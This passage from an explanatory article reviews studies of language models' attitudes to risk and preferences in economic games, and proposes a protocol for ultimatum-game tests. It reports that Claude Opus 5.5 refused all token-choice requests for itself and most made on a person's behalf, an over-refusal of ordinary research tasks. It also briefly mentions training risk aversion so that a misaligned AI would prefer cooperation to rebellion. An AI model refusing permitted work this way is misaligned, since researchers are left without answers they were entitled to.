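The leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, behaved much like this player. Correlations ranged from 0.86 to 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 for people. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses.

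GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 are in different groups here, which fits GPT-5.1's much higher certainty equivalent in the token gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues ran that experiment without extended reasoning, so GPT-5.1's nearly risk-neutral choices can't depend entirely on it. Training may have changed how the model approaches such problems even when it answers quickly.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a version its developers had trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found the same difference in other pairs of related models and conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor in it. However, they did not test separately whether the conversational models could calculate the expected values, so those models may have failed to calculate these values, or calculated them correctly and chosen on some other basis.

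Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify its choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it.

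Buchanan and Foster found that written reasoning made the choices of four small models more deterministic but had no consistent effect on their estimated risk aversion. The prompt already stated each investment's expected return, so the models didn't need reasoning to calculate it. In the preference-reversal experiment, higher reasoning settings also made answers more uniform but didn't remove the contradictions.

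*Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, a small experiment on a personal blog, shows how a model can have the correct probability and fail to use it. The prompt told several older models to maximise their expected winnings and answer without reasoning. One bet paid $50 if a 1,024-sided die landed on a prime number, and the other paid a varying amount if it didn't. The die has 172 prime numbers, so the second bet is better whenever it pays more than about $10.09.

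Claude Sonnet 4 kept choosing the second bet until its prize fell to around half a cent. Yet all the models gave close estimates when asked directly for the probability of a prime. The choices were errors because the prompt had specified the goal, though an economist who saw only the bets would infer extreme risk aversion. The author notes that most models solve the bet easily when they can reason.

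### Why an NBER study found the opposite trend

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that more advanced models had more human-like preferences. The researchers gave twelve models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a coin that has landed heads several times is due to land tails. The other six tested preferences, mostly about risk.

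On the belief questions, the advanced models gave the rational answer 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors. On the preference questions, they gave the rational answer 23 points less often and the typical human answer 27 points more often. Mikaelson and colleagues, by contrast, found that most newer models were closer to risk neutral.

One reason for the difference is that the NBER study's advanced models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) are now old. Mikaelson and colleagues' comparison begins roughly where the NBER study's ends. Models may have become more human-like until about 2024 and less so since. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made models more human-like, and Ge and colleagues' results suggest that training for mathematics could have made them less so. Neither study followed the same training methods across the whole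 period.

The two studies also measure different things. In one of the NBER questions, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. Next, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both times, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

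When equivalent choices are presented once as a gain and once as a loss, people usually take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B always took the sure option in both cases, which Bini and colleagues count as rational because it treats equivalent choices the same way.

But every option leaves the model with $1,500 on average, so it could calculate all the values correctly and still give any combination of answers. The human-like answers show that the wording mattered, but not whether the models could calculate. A model that always breaks ties in favour of the sure option would count as perfectly rational by this measure, even though that rule might have little to do with how it treats risk elsewhere.

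The prompts may also have discouraged calculation. The NBER prompt called for the choice first, then a confidence rating and an explanation of fewer than 50 words. In the sample replies that Mikaelson and colleagues print in this format, the reasoning comes before the answer.

Bini and colleagues tried to make the models more rational, with limited success. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility increased rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 percentage points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help further. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes they describe, reduced rational answers by 29 points on the three questions tested. Describing a procedure is therefore not enough to make a model follow it, at least when the model has to give its choice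 first.

### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5 is one of the main exceptions to the trend towards risk neutrality. In the token gamble, its certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself, 9.48 for another AI system and 7.98 for a person. GPT-5.6's was 9.50 in all three cases. Opus 5 was also strongly risk averse in six of the 13 stories.

Opus 5 was the least stable of the leading models in Mikaelson and colleagues' table, although they describe it in the text as substantially more stable than the others. The standard deviation of its certainty equivalent was 0.31 tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for the other three models. Reversing the order of the two options moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens but didn't affect those of the other models. Some of its apparent caution in any one version of the task may therefore come from the wording.

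Miscalculation is not a good explanation for Opus 5's caution in the stories. In one, an AI system chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review. It can have 14 out of every 100 for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Opus 5 correctly calculated that the gamble was worth 45 on average and chose the 14. It wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake and that human oversight could catch its errors.

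The study counts this as extreme risk aversion, but the reply gives reasons for wanting less autonomy that would apply even without risk. Researchers could test this by offering the model a choice between 14 decisions for certain and 45 for certain. If the model chose 14, it would be expressing a view about autonomy, and its choice in the original gamble would not measure its attitude to risk.

A dominance check could even exclude such a model as incompetent. Mikaelson and colleagues leave out of their overall risk profiles any results in which a model takes the lowest sure amount over a gamble that can't pay less, because they treat this as a failure to do the task. That is reasonable when the payoffs are money, but a model that wanted as much human review as possible should take 10 independent decisions for certain over an even chance of 80 or 10.

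The newer Opus 5.5 gave too few answers to analyse. It refused every request to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use. It also refused 69% of requests to choose them for a person. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 requests.

Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion, but their results suggest otherwise. Opus 5.5 refused the question about autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the model was reacting to the wording, and the safety filter gave no reason for the refusals. Opus 5.5 would fail Ross and colleagues' requirement that 80% of answers be valid, but that would not show that it can't calculate.

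### Attitude to risk or learned procedure

A model that passes a competence test and then makes risk-neutral choices may have a neutral attitude to risk, or it may have learned to solve number problems by multiplying each prize by its probability and choosing the larger result. Mikaelson and colleagues favour the second explanation for many newer models. It would explain why their choices are stable, because a calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded.

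But other rules can produce the same stability. In some stories, a bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models that were risk averse in these stories stayed that way when the wording changed, perhaps because they followed a rule such as "never risk the disaster".

The models also don't always maximise expected value. In one experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues used a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, and raised that expected value from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly how much of the expected value each model would give up for a guaranteed payment.

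| Model | $10 gamble | $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so a failure to calculate it can't explain the growing caution. For comparison, an investor with an *r* of 1 and no other money would give up about 13% at any stake. The models may have learned this from people, who also become more cautious as stakes rise, or developers may have trained them to be careful with large sums.

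Llama 4 Maverick's choices may instead reflect an assumption about someone else's preferences. In its written reasoning, it treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as missing information and filled in a default, which varied with the stakes. A certainty equivalent from such a model measures that assumption. Stating the decision maker's attitude to risk in the prompt would show whether the model changes its choices to match.

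Preferences may be easier to see when a calculation can't settle the choice. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on. When choosing between a gamble with known odds and a sure amount, the model switched sharply from one to the other at the point where their expected values were equal, and it showed little sign of loss aversion. But when choosing between a gamble with known even odds and a similar one with unknown odds, it strongly preferred the first. A researcher who used only the first task would have missed this aversion to unknown odds.

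Qwen3-4B's risk-neutral behaviour also disappeared when the prompt told it to act as if it were afraid. It then almost never gambled, however good the odds. It may still have calculated the expected value correctly, so a researcher could not predict from a passed competence test how it would choose when given a different role.

The St Petersburg game is a harder test for the procedure. In its standard form, it pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models on versions of this game. They warn that a model that answers cautiously may not have reached its answer as a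 person would. It could, for example, have learned the usual answer from discussions of the game.

Developers can also train a model to have a different attitude to risk. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes several methods for making Qwen3-8B choose cautiously at low stakes, and examines whether the caution carries over to astronomically high ones. The authors hope that a misaligned but risk-averse AI system would prefer cooperation to rebellion. For that, the caution would have to extend well beyond the gambles used in training.

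Fitting a utility function can hide whether a model's choices reflect the procedure it uses to choose or its attitude to risk. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which an exponent of 1 on money means risk neutrality. The exponent was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests risk aversion, and 1.33 for Olmo-3-32B-Think, which suggests risk seeking. Yet when the prompt stated the probabilities, the two models' choices had a correlation of at least 0.98.

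Both sets of fitted parameters predict the choice with the higher expected value in all three pairs of gambles, whether as gains or losses. Three pairs are too few to determine the exponent, so a model that simply maximised expected value could get either one. Ge and colleagues advise caution about interpreting the parameters. More pairs with closer expected values would narrow the range, but even an exponent of 1 would not show whether the model is indifferent to risk or has learned to multiply.

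## What to do when a model fails: exclude it, help it, or model its errors

When a model fails a competence test, researchers can exclude the model, help it with whatever it got wrong, or keep its choices and estimate its errors along with its preferences.

### Leaving the model out

Excluding models that fail copies a practice from experiments with people. In the online experiment in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), subjects answered four comprehension questions and had to leave if they got any of them wrong more than once. The main advantage of exclusion is that researchers don't need to know why a model failed, such as whether it swapped the shares or skipped the subtraction. Exclusion also keeps preferences fitted to the model's mistakes out of the results.

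However, if researchers exclude the models that fail, those that remain may not represent the rest. Huang and colleagues kept only the 28 models that could calculate the expected value of the St Petersburg game. They dropped 18, including versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 2 27B. The 18 were nine pairs, each with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version trained to follow instructions. One aim of the study was to find out how that training affects decisions about risk, but the final sample had only three pairs to compare. All three were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so the results may not apply to other developers' models.

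The entry test may also have measured something besides calculation. The game is famous, and a model can know that its expected value is infinite without working anything out. A base model may fail because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question. The version that stops after 20 tosses, which Huang and colleagues included in their main experiment, would make a better test because its expected value of $21 is less familiar. The 20 tosses contribute $1 each, and the outcome with no heads adds another $1 because it pays $2^20 with a probability of 1 in 2^20.

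Whether a model passes can depend on how the researcher asks. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models make 25 decisions about splitting points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. They scored the answers on an index that equals 1 when some utility function fits every choice. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.98 when it made the decisions one after another in a conversation, but 0.74 when a single prompt asked for all 25. People average between 0.88 and 0.98 on similar tasks. A pass mark of 0.9 would exclude Qwen only if the researcher used the single prompt. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored above 0.99 in both formats.

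An all-or-nothing cutoff also discards information, because it treats a model with 81% valid answers the same as one with 100%, and a model with 79% the same as one with none. Researchers can instead drop individual answers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) excludes only replies in which the software can't find a choice, and reports that these were less than 1% of replies for every model and game.

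Excluding invalid answers is safe when there are few of them. If 1% of answers are invalid, the measured share choosing any option can be wrong by at most one percentage point. But if 20% are invalid and the model accepts an offer in 60% of the rest, its acceptance rate over all runs could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, so we can't tell whether it accepts more than half the time. Readers can check for this problem only if they know how many answers were invalid. Of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four reported that number.

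### Helping with the calculation

Helping a model work out the payoffs makes sense when researchers want to measure its preferences and not its arithmetic. It keeps weaker models in the study. It may also be more realistic, since many people use models that can write out their reasoning or run a calculator.

A calculator removes only arithmetic errors, because the model still has to enter the right numbers. A model that swaps the two probabilities in a gamble will get the same wrong expected value with or without a calculator.

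Help can also change choices that were not mistakes. In one of Huang and colleagues' versions of the St Petersburg game, the model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price, so it could afford at most $100 per play. At temperature 0, 15 of the 28 models bid the full $100. That number rose to 22 when the prompt asked them to calculate the game's expected value before bidding.

All 28 models had already shown that they could calculate the expected value, so the request probably didn't correct their arithmetic and may only have made that value more prominent. The request made little difference in the original game, which mentioned no budget. There, 23 models gave a finite bid with the request, compared with 25 without it. Researchers have no more reason to treat one set of bids as the models' real preference than the other. A researcher who helps a model can draw conclusions only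 about that model with the same help.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, offer a way to check whether help has changed a preference. They gave models simplified medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, how likely the patient was to be ill and whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They used the two sets of answers to estimate how much weight each model's decisions gave to a missed illness relative to a false alarm.

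Ignoring deferral, suppose a model diagnoses the illness whenever its estimated probability is above 20%. This threshold implies that the model weights a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm, because at 20% the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If the true probability in those borderline cases is one in three, a researcher who assumed that the model's estimates were accurate would put the ratio at only two.

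Yamin and colleagues then state the true probability in the prompt and estimate the ratio again. If the ratio is still four, the help corrected the model's belief without changing its preference. Researchers could adapt this to the gambling game by asking the model separately for the gamble's expected value and comparing its certainty equivalent with that answer. They would then state the correct value and check whether the gap stayed the same.

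Worked examples are a riskier form of help. Wang and colleagues found that adding an example affected models' choices about sharing but not the consistency of their choices about risk. In Ross and colleagues' gambling game, one example of a cautious answer changed GPT-4's choices, although telling it to be risk averse had no reliable effect. An example meant to explain the rules can therefore also teach a strategy, so it is safer to show how payoffs are calculated without showing anyone's choice.

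### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels and colleagues keep all of a model's valid choices and estimate its preferences and errors at the same time. Their Preference-Behavior Model, published in October 2026, starts with a utility function:

*U* = { *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE* } / 10

*X* is the player's own money, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weight on money is *m*, and *a* is the share of that weight placed on the partner's money. The weight on inequality is *q*, which is negative for a player who likes a large gap, and the weight on the environment is *v*. The absolute values of *m*, *q* and *v* add up to 1. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt function, this one applies the same penalty for inequality whichever player is ahead.

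Five more parameters describe how the player turns these values into choices.

| Parameter | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Discounting | The player gives less weight to later rounds |
| One-step planning (ω) | In some decisions, the player considers only the current round |
| Decision precision (*h*) | The player chooses better actions more often, but not always the best one |
| Repetition (*b*) | The player tends to repeat its last action, or to avoid it |
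| Lapses (ε) | The player sometimes picks an action at random |

For each way of planning, the probability of an action is proportional to *e*^(*hQ*), where *Q* is the action's value, and the exponent gains an extra *b* if the action repeats the last one. With 11 possible actions, the overall probability is

*P* = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)*P*(full planning) + ω*P*(one step)] + ε/11

Suppose a selfish player in the last round of a public goods game has 10 tokens and gets back 0.75 of each token it contributes. It therefore loses 0.25 tokens, or 0.025 in units of utility, on each one. With a precision of 20, each contribution level is about 39% less likely than the level one token below it, and the player contributes 1.5 tokens on average. An analyst who could adjust only the preferences would have to attribute those contributions to some kind of concern for others.

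Abels and colleagues applied the model to three two-player games: a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool resource dilemma. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of the money they kept if together they contribute too little. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The games lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt stated the rule the partner would follow.

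Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played under 24 persona profiles. One profile described a player who cared only about their own money, another described one who cared as much about equality as about the environment, and a third described one who cared about none of the outcomes.

The researchers fitted the parameters to three-quarters of the scenarios and predicted the choices in the rest. The full model, which fitted both preferences and error parameters, predicted better on all six measures in every game than a version that fixed the preferences at those in the persona's instructions and fitted only the error parameters. It also assigned higher probabilities to the actual choices, and predicted them more accurately, than a version that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions.

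That last comparison is fairly easy to win, because a nearly perfect decision-maker gives almost no probability to any action but the best. None of the alternatives had both fitted preferences and simple random noise, so the results don't show whether the parameters for discounting, planning and repetition are needed.

Parameters fitted in one game also helped predict choices in another. They were usually at least as accurate as a perfect planner that knew the persona's instructions.

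Standard questionnaires predicted play in the games less well. Abels and colleagues gave the models 15 sets of choices, ten of them established tests, such as dividing money with a passive recipient or giving up money for an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models gave the recipient's money about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's money and generally less to the environment than in the questionnaires. They therefore earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted, even in the final round, so trouble planning ahead can't be the whole explanation.

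Abels and colleagues suggest that isolated choices may reveal different preferences from games in which several goals compete. But the questionnaires also stated what each person would receive, while in the games the models had to work it out from the rules. A model may have accounted for the cost of its own contribution but not for the partner's gain. Asking the model for both players' payoffs would test this. The models may also have given less weight to the payoff of a partner who followed a stated rule, much as Houser and Kurzban's students gave less when they played with computers.

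The Preference-Behavior Model has no parameter for misread payoffs. If a language model cares only about its own money but mistakes each player's earnings for the other's, it will choose whatever earns its partner the most. The best fit sets *a* to 1 and describes a perfect altruist who makes no errors. The inequality term can't reveal the mistake, because the gap between the players is the same size either way. If the language model makes the same swap in every game, the fitted parameters will also predict its choices in games they were not fitted to.

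### Why choices alone can't separate goals from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is simply to choose the planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

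Any goal is therefore compatible with any behaviour. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But when Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, some absurd explanations were among the simplest. Applied to a responder who refuses $3, they are:

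- The responder wants nothing and refuses anyway.
- All it wants is to do exactly what it does, including refusing $3.
- It wants the opposite of what it does and always picks the worst option.

A sensible explanation, such as that the responder dislikes unfairness and sometimes miscalculates, has to specify how large the errors are and when they occur. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that this makes it more complex than the absurd explanations. The opposite explanation, that the responder loves unfairness but makes errors that lead to the same choices, is about as complex as the sensible one. These results assume that complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

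Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires assumptions that can't be drawn from the behaviour itself. Abels and colleagues assume that precision can't be negative, which rules out a player that seeks the worst outcome, and their prior probabilities favour players who plan well. They acknowledge that fitting everything together may not separate preferences from errors uniquely. For example, a low contribution could come from indifference to the partner, short-sighted planning or heavy discounting.

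A competence test helps distinguish errors from preferences, because its right answers don't depend on the model's preferences. If a model correctly states that accepting an offer would give it $3 and the other player $7, it is much less likely to have refused the offer because it mixed up the two shares.

The proof also applies to test answers, because they are behaviour too. One could argue that the model wants to give wrong answers, or that it calculates correctly in the test but not in the game. The test is informative only if the model tries to answer correctly and uses the same ability when it plays. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that it plays perfectly. Researchers can partly check the second assumption by stating the payoffs in the game and seeing whether the model's choices change.

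### A protocol for the ultimatum game

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the envy parameter, α, of a model that responds to whole-dollar offers from a pool of $10. The researcher should record the exact model version and use the same role, reasoning setting, tools and answer format in the tests and the game. Answer format can affect a model's choices. Wang and colleagues found that replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed 55% of the decisions they compared.

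Wang and colleagues recommend the provider's default temperature and a fixed random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Each repeated run should have its own recorded seed, because reusing one could produce the same answer 100 times. For tasks with several questions, they prefer one continuous conversation, as in a session with a human subject. In a competence test, however, each question should start a new conversation so that the test answers can't influence the model's choices in the game.

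The labels and order of the choices should vary. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each game in four forms, combining two ways of assigning the letters J and P to the actions with two orders for the options. With 25 runs of each form, a researcher would have 100 answers per offer and 1,100 for the 11 offers from $0 to $10.

The checks would then run in this order:

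1. **Rules.** Ask what each player receives after a refusal and whether another offer follows.
2. **Payoffs.** For each offer, ask what each player receives if the model accepts.
3. **Stated goals.** Tell the model to maximise its own money. It should accept every offer of $1 or more. Then tell it to subtract a dollar from its payoff for every dollar it is behind, and to accept only if the result is above zero. It should refuse offers up to $3 and accept the rest.
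4. **The game.** Present each offer without a goal or a calculation field.
5. **The game with payoffs.** Repeat it with both players' payoffs in the prompt.

The goals need separate scores because a model that accepts every offer does perfectly on the first goal but gets four of the 11 offers wrong on the second.

The researcher should also report the share of invalid answers, the accuracy for each player's payoff, and the acceptance rate for each offer, letter and order. A reliability score would measure how closely the choices fit a single switching point. The researcher should estimate α as a range, both with and without stated payoffs.

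| Pattern of results | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| The model passes every test and has one clear switching point, which stays the same when the prompt states the payoffs | The range for α describes the model's choices under these settings |
| It fails the payoff test but can use payoffs stated in the prompt | The range for α applies only when the prompt states the payoffs |
| It passes the payoff test, but its choices change when the prompt states the payoffs | It may not have used what it knew, or it may have reacted to the new wording, so the researcher should report both ranges |
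| It knows the payoffs but can't follow the stated goals | Its choices may not reflect what it values, so they give no estimate of α |
| It passes the tests but refuses an even split | Envy can't explain that refusal, and the model may have another motive |
| It passes the tests, but its choices depend on the letters or the order | No single α describes it, and the researcher should report the size of the effect |
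| It gives many invalid answers | The missing answers put limits on each acceptance rate but don't show that the model can't calculate |

A model with a small, measured error rate may still be usable. Suppose a model swaps the shares in 10% of its answers to the payoff test and accepts $3 in 52% of the games. If it swaps them equally often when it plays, and always accepts when it reads $3 as $7, then its acceptance rate when it reads the offer correctly is

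(0.52 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.47

The corrected acceptance rate for $3 is about 47%. This is below half, so if the model usually refuses $2 and accepts $4, its switching point moves from $3 to $4, and the range for α rises from 0.33–0.75 to 0.75–2. The version with stated payoffs can test this correction. If swapped shares were the only problem and stating the payoffs prevents the swap, the model should accept $3 about 47% of the time in that version.
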